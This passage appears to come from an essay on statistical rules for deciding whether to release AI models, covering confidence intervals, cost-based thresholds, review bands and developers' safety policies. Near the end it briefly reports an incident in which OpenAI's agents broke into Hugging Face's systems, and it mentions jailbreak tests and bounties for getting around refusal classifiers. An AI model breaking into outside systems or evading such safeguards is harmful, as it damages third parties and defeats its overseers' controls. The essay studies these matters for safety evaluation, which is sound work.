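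The interval contains both thresholds, so the verdict was undecided before and after the change. Under simple acceptance, the same score would have passed at 90% and failed at 95%. The interval rule would also have given different verdicts if the score had been 131 out of 137, which would have passed at 90% and been undecided at 95%. Epstein himself says that a regulator using such a benchmark would need a threshold set before the results are known.

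The verdict also depends on whether the answer key is right. If one of the leader's 127 correct answers was marked correct only because the key was wrong, the corrected interval would be 86.2% to 95.5%, and the result would stay undecided. With two such errors, the interval would be 85.3% to 94.9%, which is wholly below 95%, and the verdict would become "models fail". To clear the 95% threshold, the model would need 136 or 137 correct answers.

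Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% made the verdict easier to change. At 90%, the leading model would have had to lose 11 correct answers for the verdict to become "models fail", or gain four to pass. At 95%, losing two would have been enough to change the verdict.

Errors in the answer keys are a realistic concern. Epstein wrote all the keys himself, and the independent review he plans has not happened yet. He found one key that relied on a 2017 source, although the national guideline on rheumatic fever had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models had given the current answer and been marked wrong. Before he corrected the key, the top-scoring model had 126 correct answers, and one more wrong key would have changed the verdict.

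Testing only the leader has a further problem, which is that the highest of 28 scores is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck. Epstein notes that his rule doesn't correct for this. He also reached the undecided verdict by hand, because his software gives no verdict while any result is unmeasured. He estimates that if the leader kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%.

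### The cost to good models

The main objection to guarded acceptance is that it delays most of the good models near the threshold. In the running example, 88% of models with a true accuracy of 92% would get an inconclusive result, as would three in ten of those with a true accuracy of 95%. Small teams would find the rule especially hard to meet. If all 133 scenarios in Maiorano's marketing assistant gate had been safety tests, a model would have had to get at least 132 right for its whole interval to clear the 95% requirement.

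Stricter statistics make it even harder for good updates to pass. In a simulation, Lonkar gave the beneficial updates a true improvement five times the required minimum. With 5,000 test observations and another 5,000 to check the scoring for each measure, the gate accepted only 53% to 76% of these updates, depending on how biased the scoring was. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. No harmful update passed in any of the simulated campaigns. Lonkar's method is unusually cautious because it caps the total risk of error across an unlimited series of updates. He did not test it on a real agent.

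An inconclusive result doesn't block the model, which partly answers the objection. The team can run a longer test or send the case to a person. With 1,000 questions, a model at 92% would pass about 58% of the time. Both options are slower than an automatic release, but the delay reflects a real gap in the evidence, which would still exist under simple acceptance but go unreported.

The burden also depends on how many models are near the threshold. In the earlier example, nine in ten of a team's candidates had a true accuracy of 97% and the rest had 88%. Guarded acceptance would pass 98% of the good ones, and the share of bad models among those that passed would fall from about 2.5% to 0.02%. With 200 questions, however, the rule would be nearly unworkable for a team whose models are mostly at 91% or 92%. That team would have to run longer tests, improve the models or accept more risk.

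Guarded acceptance is least helpful for deciding how much risk to accept. The 2.5% comes from the convention of using 95% intervals, and it is the same whether the model is a marketing assistant that the team can roll back in an hour or one whose mistakes could injure someone.

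## Setting the decision by the costs of error

On the third view, the decision rule should depend on the probability that the model fails the criterion and the harm each kind of mistake would do, so no single confidence level suits every gate. For the marketing firm, holding back a good version for a week may do more harm than releasing a bad one and rolling it back.

OIML accepts the same logic for physical products. A manufacturer that wants to minimise cost and has a suitable economic model can calculate the acceptance limit.

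### Deploy or block

Let $q$ be the probability, given the test result, that the model does not meet the criterion. A false pass costs $C_{FP}$ and a false block costs $C_{FB}$, while correct decisions cost nothing. Deploying then has an expected cost of $q\,C_{FP}$, and blocking has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{FB}$. The team should deploy when

$$q\,C_{FP} < (1-q)\,C_{FB}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q < \frac{C_{FB}}{C_{FP}+C_{FB}}$$

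Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the team doesn't have to express either in money. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language models that review code. If accepting a faulty patch does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject any patch with at least a 50% chance of failing. If accepting a faulty patch does ten times as much harm, the cut-off falls to 9.1%.

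For the running example, with every true accuracy equally likely beforehand, the exact calculation is

$$q = \frac{\int_0^{0.9} p^{184}(1-p)^{16}\,dp}{\int_0^{1} p^{184}(1-p)^{16}\,dp} = 0.201$$

The table shows what follows for several cost ratios, on a test of 200 questions with a 90% threshold.

| Cost of a false pass, in false blocks | Deploy if the probability of failing is below | Correct answers needed | Model with 184 |
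|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 181 | Deploy |
| 2 | 33.3% | 183 | Deploy |
| 4 | 20% | 185 | Block |
| 20 | 4.8% | 188 | Block |
| 39 | 2.5% | 189 | Block |

If a false pass is four times as bad as a false block, the decision is almost a tie, because deploying has an expected loss of 0.804 false blocks and blocking has one of 0.799. The break-even ratio is 3.97, so a team only has to judge whether a false pass would be more or less than about four times as bad as a false block. If it would be 20 times as bad, blocking is clearly better, because deploying has about five times the expected loss.

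These figures treat every failure to meet the criterion as equally bad, which is rarely true. A model with a true accuracy of 89.9% does almost no more harm than one at 90%. In the running example, the probability that the true accuracy is below 88% is only about 4%, so most of the 20.1% chance of missing the requirement comes from shortfalls of less than two points. A team that cares mainly about large shortfalls could give them more weight as they grow, or apply the rule with 88% as the threshold.

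### The starting belief

The calculation above assumes that every accuracy is equally likely, but most teams know enough about a model they have built to consider some accuracies more likely than others. The next table repeats the calculation with other starting beliefs. In the last two rows, the belief carries as much weight as an earlier 100-question test, such as one of the previous version.

| Belief before the test | Probability of failing after 184 of 200 | False pass costs 2 | Costs 4 | Costs 20 |
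|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every accuracy equally likely | 20.1% | Deploy | Block | Block |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice | 17.4% | Deploy | Deploy | Block |
| As if 95 of 100 had been correct | 4.4% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| As if 88 of 100 had been correct | 38.8% | Block | Block | Block |

Two starting beliefs that both count as neutral lead to opposite decisions when the cost ratio is four to one. The more informative starting beliefs affect the decision more than the costs do, since each leads to the same decision at all three ratios.

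A team's beliefs about its whole range of candidates can even make a passing score a reason to block a model. In the earlier example, nine in ten of a team's models had a true accuracy of 97% and the rest had 88%. A 97% model would very rarely get 16 questions wrong out of 200, so a model that scores 184, which is above the threshold, has an 89% probability of being one of the weak ones. The team should block it even if the two errors are equally bad.

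Factories have a better source for these beliefs, which is measurement of their own output. In one of OIML's examples, a manufacturer of precision resistors measures a large sample with a very accurate instrument and finds that about 10% are out of tolerance. It then inspects every resistor with a faster, less accurate meter, using a guard band only a quarter as wide as the expanded uncertainty. Of every 100 resistors, it accepts 84, of which one is bad, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. The narrow band is enough because the manufacturer knows how many bad resistors to expect. An AI team with hundreds of similar past releases might be able to make a comparable estimate, but a developer testing a new kind of model has no such record.

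### When review is worth its cost

With a third action, sending the case to a person, the tie at four to one looks different. Suppose that a review costs $C_R$ and always reaches the right decision. It is then the cheapest action when

$$\frac{C_R}{C_{FP}} < q < 1-\frac{C_R}{C_{FB}}$$

Below this band, a false pass is too unlikely to justify a review. Above it, the model is so likely to be bad that the team should block it without one. The following bands assume that a review costs half as much as a false block and, as before, that every accuracy was equally likely beforehand.

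| Cost of a false pass | Review when the probability of failing is | Correct answers that lead to review | Model with 184 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% to 50% | 181 to 183 | Deploy |
| 4 | 12.5% to 50% | 181 to 185 | Review |
| 20 | 2.5% to 50% | 181 to 188 | Review |

The three-outcome version of guarded acceptance treats 172 to 188 as inconclusive, a much wider range at the lower end. The cost rule gives a similar band when the cost of a review is low, running from 175 to 188 at four to one if a review costs a tenth of a false block. Guarded acceptance therefore suits a team that can investigate most borderline cases. The band disappears when the cost of a review is high enough, which at four to one is 0.8 false blocks, and the team then has to choose between deploying and blocking.

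Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem for decades under the name "reject option", where "reject" means giving no answer rather than blocking. The classic solution is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for the case where both errors cost 1 and abstaining costs $c$, which must be less than 0.5. A classifier choosing between two answers should abstain when the probability of either one lies between $c$ and $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, it should answer only when one answer has a probability above 80%, so the running example, with a 79.9% probability of meeting the requirement, would just miss automatic release. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form that also covers unequal costs, which is to abstain whenever the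 expected loss from acting is at least the cost of abstaining.

The theory of three-way decisions allows for reviewers' mistakes by assigning a separate cost to each action in each situation. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses it to decide whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, refusing a clear one costs 4, and asking about a clear one costs 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2, because a person who insists may lead the robot to carry it out. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, these costs imply that the robot should execute it only if the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. The robot should refuse if that probability is below 40%, and ask otherwise.

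In a release gate, let $r_g$ be the cost of reviewing a model that meets the criterion and $r_b$ the cost of reviewing one that doesn't, including the reviewer's mistakes. The review band then runs from

$$\frac{r_g}{C_{FP}-r_b+r_g} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{C_{FB}-r_g}{C_{FB}-r_g+r_b}$$

Suppose that a false pass costs 4, a false block costs 1 and the staff time for a review costs 0.2. With a perfect reviewer, review is the best choice when the probability that the model is bad lies between 5% and 80%. If the reviewer instead releases one bad model in five and blocks one good model in ten, the expected cost of a review rises to 1.0 for a bad model ($r_b$) and 0.3 for a good one ($r_g$), and the band shrinks to between 9% and 41%.

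Many gates, including Maiorano's, set their middle band without using costs. Barking Iguana's *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate*, a practitioner's guide, sets the band by noise. A team runs the same test five times on an unchanged system and treats any drop smaller than the resulting spread as inconclusive. The team then repeats the test and counts a second result inside the band as a pass. The guide correctly describes the false-block rate and the miss rate as "the same dial", but a team can't work out from the noise where to set that dial. In a cost-based approach, noise affects the probability of failing, and the costs determine how high that probability may be.

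One cut-off may not suit every criterion. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, gives unequal costs as one reason for using several thresholds instead of one. The marketing assistant's gate could allow a much higher probability of missing the 15-second response target than of failing the safety tests.

### Keeping the costs out of the probability

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class, which did better than Chow's rule in their tests on remote-sensing images.

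Derner found a more drastic failure in one version of the robot gate, which took its probabilities from a vote among ten answers by the same language model. The votes were often unanimous, so the rule had few distinct probabilities to use, and with two of the six model configurations the robot never executed a clear instruction. A version that combined the vote with graded ratings of risk and ambiguity avoided this. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, and its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an unguarded agent. In new settings, its average loss was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons.

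Another risk of using a language model to estimate the probability is that telling the model the costs can change its estimate. Kudum and colleagues asked four models to estimate whether software patches would fail, and showed each model the same patches under two sets of costs. When a false acceptance became ten times as costly, the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, some up and some down, although the evidence was unchanged. Part of this was ordinary variation between calls, but the movement clearly exceeded that variation for three of the four models. One model often repeated the cut-off printed in the prompt as its own estimate.

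The decisions also got worse. Under the high-cost prompt, all four models did worse than a rule that rejects every patch. When the researchers applied the same high-cost cut-off to the estimates made under equal costs, every model's losses fell, but none beat rejecting everything, so the fix did not produce a useful approval rule. A team should get the probability first, without mentioning costs, and then apply the cut-off in code. In the running example, these steps are already separate, because $q$ follows from the score and the starting belief.

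### The AGO gate

The AGO gate of Zeloni and colleagues puts a probability at the centre of a working release process. It compares a candidate version $B$ with the current version $A$ and calculates the regression risk

$$\rho = P(p_B < p_A - 0.03)$$

$\rho$ is the probability, given both test results, that the candidate's true pass rate is more than three points below the current version's. By default, the gate deploys the candidate if $\rho$ is below 0.5, sends it to a person if $\rho$ is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and blocks it if $\rho$ is 0.8 or higher. Teams can change the three-point margin and both cut-offs. The calculation treats the two test runs as independent even when they use the same questions, which tends to overstate the uncertainty.

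The simulation used tests of 20, 30, 50, 100 and 200 items, with 1,000 repetitions at each size. The items fell into three groups, on which the current version had true pass rates of 90%, 85% and 80%. The candidate's true pass rates were either five points lower in all three groups, the same in all three, or five points higher in all three. Zeloni and colleagues compared AGO with a point-estimate rule that releases a candidate if its measured pass rate is no more than three points below the current version's. The table shows the share of candidates released by that rule and by AGO's stricter profile, which has a review threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

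| Items | Worse version, point estimate | Worse version, stricter AGO | Unchanged version, point estimate | Unchanged version, stricter AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 76.6% | 70.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 82.1% | 76.2% |

The stricter profile released fewer of the worsened versions than the point-estimate rule at every size, 22.2% to 35.1% compared with 29.3% to 41.8%. It also raised false alarms, blocking or sending to review 23.8% to 48.6% of the unchanged versions. The point-estimate rule held back many of these too, so the stricter profile held back only about four to eight percentage points more. That increase was similar to the two to nine points by which it reduced releases of worsened versions. At 200 items, both rules released almost all of the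 improved versions.

AGO's default profile offered no such protection. It released 29.8% to 43.9% of the worsened versions, which at some sizes was as many as the point-estimate rule or more. With its cut-off of 0.5, the profile blocks a version when a loss of more than three points is more likely than not. If the starting belief is neutral, this happens almost exactly when the measured loss is more than three points, so the default profile nearly reproduces the rule it was meant to improve on. The benefit came from lowering the cut-off, since calculating a probability achieved little on its own.

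Suppose the current version answers 185 of 200 questions correctly and the candidate answers 180. The regression risk is about 43%, and AGO's default statistical gate would let the candidate through. (AGO has other checks, and a single failed case can send the whole run to a person.) Guarded acceptance with the same margin would not accept the candidate, because it requires a risk of about 2.5% or less. In the simulation with 200 items, such a rule would release fewer than 1% of the worsened versions, but only about 14% of the unchanged ones.

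Zeloni and colleagues justify AGO's caution by comparing costs, since an unnecessary review takes up a consultant's time and a missed regression causes an incident in production. But if a review always reaches the right decision, their default cut-offs fit a company that considers a false block two and a half times as bad as a false pass. Asking for a review from a regression risk of 0.5 makes sense when a false pass costs twice as much as a review, and blocking from 0.8 makes sense when a false block costs five times as much as a review. If an incident costs as much as 20 reviews, review should start at a risk of 0.05.

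The better defence of high cut-offs is practical. AGO's users often have only a few dozen test cases, and with so little evidence a 5% cut-off would send nearly every harmless update to a consultant. This defence depends on reviews being expensive compared with incidents, so a company that relies on it should work out both costs for itself.

### Choosing the costs to get the answer

The obvious objection to this approach is that a team can choose its costs and prior to get the decision it wants. In the running example, a product manager who wants to ship could argue that a false pass is three times as bad as a false block, rather than five times. If the ratio is fixed at four, the manager could get the same result by switching from one neutral prior to another. The numbers look precise, but often nobody can defend them. Derner says openly that the robot's costs express a preference and are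 not estimates.

Choosing a fixed confidence level also implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, though less visibly. Guarded acceptance requires 189 correct answers in the running example. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, the cost rule sets the same pass mark when a false pass is between about 32 and 62 times as bad as a false block. Few teams that use 95% intervals have discussed whether that ratio fits their product. A team that considers 40 to one unreasonable for a marketing assistant should also consider the pass mark unreasonable.

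This reply shows that a confidence level isn't neutral, but it doesn't remove the temptation to manipulate the costs. Everyone recognises 95% as a convention, so a team that quietly moved to 80% would attract attention, while one that chose a cost ratio of three would not. The protection has to come from procedure, such as writing down the costs and the prior before the test, as Epstein did with his decision rule for medical questions, and recording any later change. Zeloni and colleagues keep AGO's margin, cut-offs and prior in a versioned profile that they report with every run. Their neutral prior also keeps favourable memories of earlier versions out of the calculation, but it excludes real evidence about those versions too.

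Teams can also repeat the calculation over the range of costs and priors that a reasonable critic might propose, and refer the case to a person if the decision changes within that range. If everyone involved puts the cost ratio between six and 30, the running example fails under both neutral priors, so they don't need to agree on a single figure. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids using costs by limiting how often a classifier may abstain. A release team could similarly decide how many reviews its staff can handle each month and refer the cases closest to the threshold, up to that number. This makes the workload predictable, but the number of risky models that go unreviewed depends on how busy the reviewers are.

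These remedies help little when the worst outcome is very bad and nobody can say how bad. The frontier developer's limit on break-in tasks is 20%, and guarded acceptance passes a model that completes 28 or fewer out of 200. If a false pass is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the cost rule allows at most 23. If a false pass is 100,000 times as bad, the maximum is 17. A model that completed 20 tasks would be released under the first ratio and blocked under the second, and the developer has no evidence for choosing between them.

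## Treating a danger threshold as crossed unless it can be ruled out

On the fourth view, a developer must treat a model as above a danger threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. This removes the need to decide how many times worse a false pass is than a false block.

In the break-in example, a model passes guarded acceptance if it completes 28 or fewer of the 200 tasks and is blocked only if it completes 52 or more. A developer who treats the threshold as crossed unless it can be ruled out would treat a score of 29 the same way as a score of 52.

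Besides sampling error, the developer has to consider that a model may score low because the testers gave it poor tools or weak prompts, and that an attacker might get better performance from it. For this reason, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes evaluation results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. To rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer therefore needs an argument about what capable attackers could achieve with it, and a narrow confidence interval is only part of that argument.

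When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it usually adds stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and withholds the model only if those safeguards aren't good enough.

### How strong the safeguards must be

Suppose that a model above the threshold would do harm $H$ if the developer released it without safeguards, and that a model below it would do none. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is above the threshold, $S$ the cost of the safeguards and $e$ the share of the harm they prevent. Releasing the model with safeguards then has an expected cost of

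$$S + q(1-e)H$$

If $H$ is 100, $S$ is 1 and the loss from withholding the model is 6, a 20% chance of danger makes releasing the model without safeguards a bad choice, because the expected loss is 20. Safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm reduce the expected loss to 5, including $S$, so releasing it with them has the lowest expected loss.

A developer who treats the threshold as crossed sets $q$ to 1. The same safeguards then leave an expected cost of 21, so the developer should withhold the model. The safeguards would have to prevent more than 95% of the harm to justify a release, compared with 75% when $q$ is 20%. This rule is stricter than the cost-based approach, but it protects people only if the developer tests the safeguards to the higher standard.

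### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains an explicit version of this rule. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To keep a model under the company's baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), Anthropic had to show that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

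Ruling out the threshold meant mapping the likely routes to harm and running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers with a realistic attacker's resources also had to try, and fail, to get useful results from a version without safety training. Finally, staff had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

The words "sufficiently far" create a kind of guard band, mainly to allow for future improvement in the model's capabilities. Anthropic required full testing again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and prompting. A model just below the threshold could cross it before the next tests.

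Anthropic promised that if it couldn't make its case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would apply the stricter ASL-3 protections and check that the model didn't need ASL-4. If the ASL-3 protections weren't ready, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for certain topics. Anthropic would withdraw a model only if those measures failed, which it expected to be rare.

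Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 later that month. The company had clearly ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for every earlier model, but Claude Opus 4's knowledge of weapons-related topics had improved so much that it could no longer do so, though it had not determined that the model needed them. It did rule out the need for ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4 and for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

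Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related information. It offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems.

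Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows that the company began preparing these measures when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. A developer that waits until it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold may have to choose between a long delay and a poorly protected release. Anthropic described its decision to activate the protections for Opus 4 as provisional, and said it might remove or adjust them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

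### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's policy has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met that definition.

The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions requiring extensive literature searches, and it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. That is a large gain, but with only ten questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the agent's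 score runs from 17% to 69%.

Seven outside experts who tried the agent thought it could cut days of research to minutes. They also found errors that could set people with some experience back by months.

OpenAI based its decision partly on the trend across models. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each improvement looked minor by itself, but several together could put a model over the threshold. Lonkar's fixed reference version guards against the reverse problem, in which many small losses add up.

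Because of this doubt, OpenAI added extra safeguards. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that these included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A critic argued in *ChatGPT Agent*, a post published the week after the release, that OpenAI's security standard for High models was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it.

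OpenAI later gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026, it was treating all its recent models as High in biology.

The same month, OpenAI applied the rule to cybersecurity. It had judged the preceding coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable in that field but below High. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but could not rule it out. According to Fortune (2026), the company responded with safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, omitted the uncertainty when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high'". OpenAI later extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

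### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The company based its statement on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, and published no scores with it.

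At this level, the doubt affected development as well as release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown both to this doubt and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

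By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

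These demonstrations are stronger evidence than a benchmark score. A working attack shows that the model has the skill, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt. A dangerous capability is therefore easier to confirm than to rule out, which is a reason to add safeguards before it is confirmed. OpenAI used the 25 days between the first warning about Astra and the finding to strengthen its protections.

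OpenAI still released the model, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and account monitoring have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

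A developer can decide that no available safeguard is enough. OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who use it with people who don't. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in biology, with 153 participants. On the main measure, 5.2% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. Those rates match four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

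The group without AI did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result doesn't rule out that the models helped, because a trial with only nine successes in total provides little information about the size of any effect. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI making people much less successful or nearly tripling their success rate.

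If AI assistance had truly doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of producing a statistically significant result. Treating a non-significant result as proof of safety would therefore reward developers for running small trials.

Hong and colleagues also modelled success on individual tasks, and estimated that AI assistance raised it by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result was in the opposite direction, and both are compatible with no effect. Even a modest gain per task could matter in a long project. If assistance multiplied the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by about 2.7.

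The trial also used models from mid-2025, so even a precise result would not show that the models of late 2026 are safe.

#### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test lets a researcher support a claim of little or no difference. The researcher starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and can claim equivalence only if the data contradict that assumption. In a conventional test, the researcher instead checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect.

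The usual method, two one-sided tests, requires the researcher to choose a lower and an upper bound in advance. One test has to show that the effect is above the lower bound and the other that it is below the upper bound. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring a 90% confidence interval to be wholly between the bounds. For a dangerous capability, only the upper bound matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a danger. If $U$ is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, and $M$ is the smallest ratio that would cause concern, the test has to reject

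$$H_0: U \ge M$$

This has the same form as the non-inferiority test for updates, except that the margin limits an increase in danger instead of a loss of quality.

In the biology trial, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the main ratio is between about 2.3 and 2.9, depending on the method. If the developer had set $M$ at 5 before the trial, it could rule out an uplift that large. If it had set $M$ at 2, it could not, and under the fourth view it would have to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

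#### Planning a study around missed dangers

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers should plan these studies mainly to avoid missing a real danger, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. Behavioural scientists usually worry more about reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

They recommend that a study have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. If a result is not significant, researchers should then run an equivalence test. When a study measures many outcomes, they should also report the results without the usual strict corrections for multiple comparisons, because those corrections can hide a real risk.

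Studies need many more participants to detect smaller effects. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a study would need roughly 110 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, but more than 1,000 for a twofold one. The fivefold threshold is therefore easier to test but lenient, since a model that raised the success rate from 6.6% to 26% would still be below it.

A larger study also wouldn't make the tasks more realistic. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute safer tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it.

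### The costs of precaution

Safeguards slow down legitimate users and use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, and says that its new security requirements substantially delayed research. OpenAI also expects Astra's protections to interrupt some harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

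Some of these drawbacks reduce safety. A security engineer finding and fixing a flaw often needs the same help as an attacker exploiting it. If the filters block both, a false alarm can leave the flaw in place. OpenAI's plan to give vetted defenders wider access should reduce this problem, but reaching them all will take time.

A second objection is that "cannot rule out" may become permanent. Many dangerous-capability tests use tasks that are easier than the real threat, assuming that a model that fails the easier task can't do the harder one. For example, Anthropic was willing to rule out its two thresholds for automated AI research if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. A model that passes such a test might be dangerous, but passing doesn't prove it. The doubt remains until someone builds a harder test, and models may soon pass that one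 too.

OpenAI's biology ratings fit this pattern. Anthropic foresaw it in its 2025 policy, where a footnote describes a possible "substantial period" when models aren't demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still can't rule out the risk. The protections Anthropic introduced provisionally for Opus 4 have also lasted, since its 2026 policy includes a plan to maintain or improve them.

A permanent rating may be correct, because the models may really be dangerous. But when every new model gets the same rating, the rating no longer distinguishes them, and the developer has to rely on finer distinctions or on the strength of the safeguards. The rule can still produce different answers where tests are informative enough. For example, OpenAI placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High and confirmed Astra as Critical.

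### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

The third objection is that a developer may do little to improve safety by acting alone. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites this collective action problem as the reason for a major change in the company's commitments.

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. If it couldn't implement the required safeguards, it would restrict deployment and further training. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

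Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The recommendations still put the burden of proof on the developer, which "should make a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But the consequence of failing to make that argument has changed. For the most advanced capabilities, Anthropic promises specific work on security, monitoring and alignment, but doesn't guarantee a level of safety. It also promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, and makes further commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

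The collective action argument is stronger against withholding a model than against adding safeguards. A pause helps competitors, while a filter for weapons-related questions lets the developer keep selling the model. Safeguards are also most useful when a developer is ahead, because attackers can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic is right that one company's restraint can't control the total risk. But its solution is dangerous because if every developer makes its precautions depend on the others, they can all lower their standards together.

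Anthropic also moved away from fixed safety levels for future models because it couldn't yet specify which evaluations would show that a threshold had been crossed. The change makes the policy more flexible but harder to check. The company warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

The threshold for automated AI research changed again just over five weeks later. In February, it was a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. The second alternative partly applies the fourth view,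 because Anthropic doesn't have to prove that automation caused the acceleration.

### How precisely developers state their thresholds

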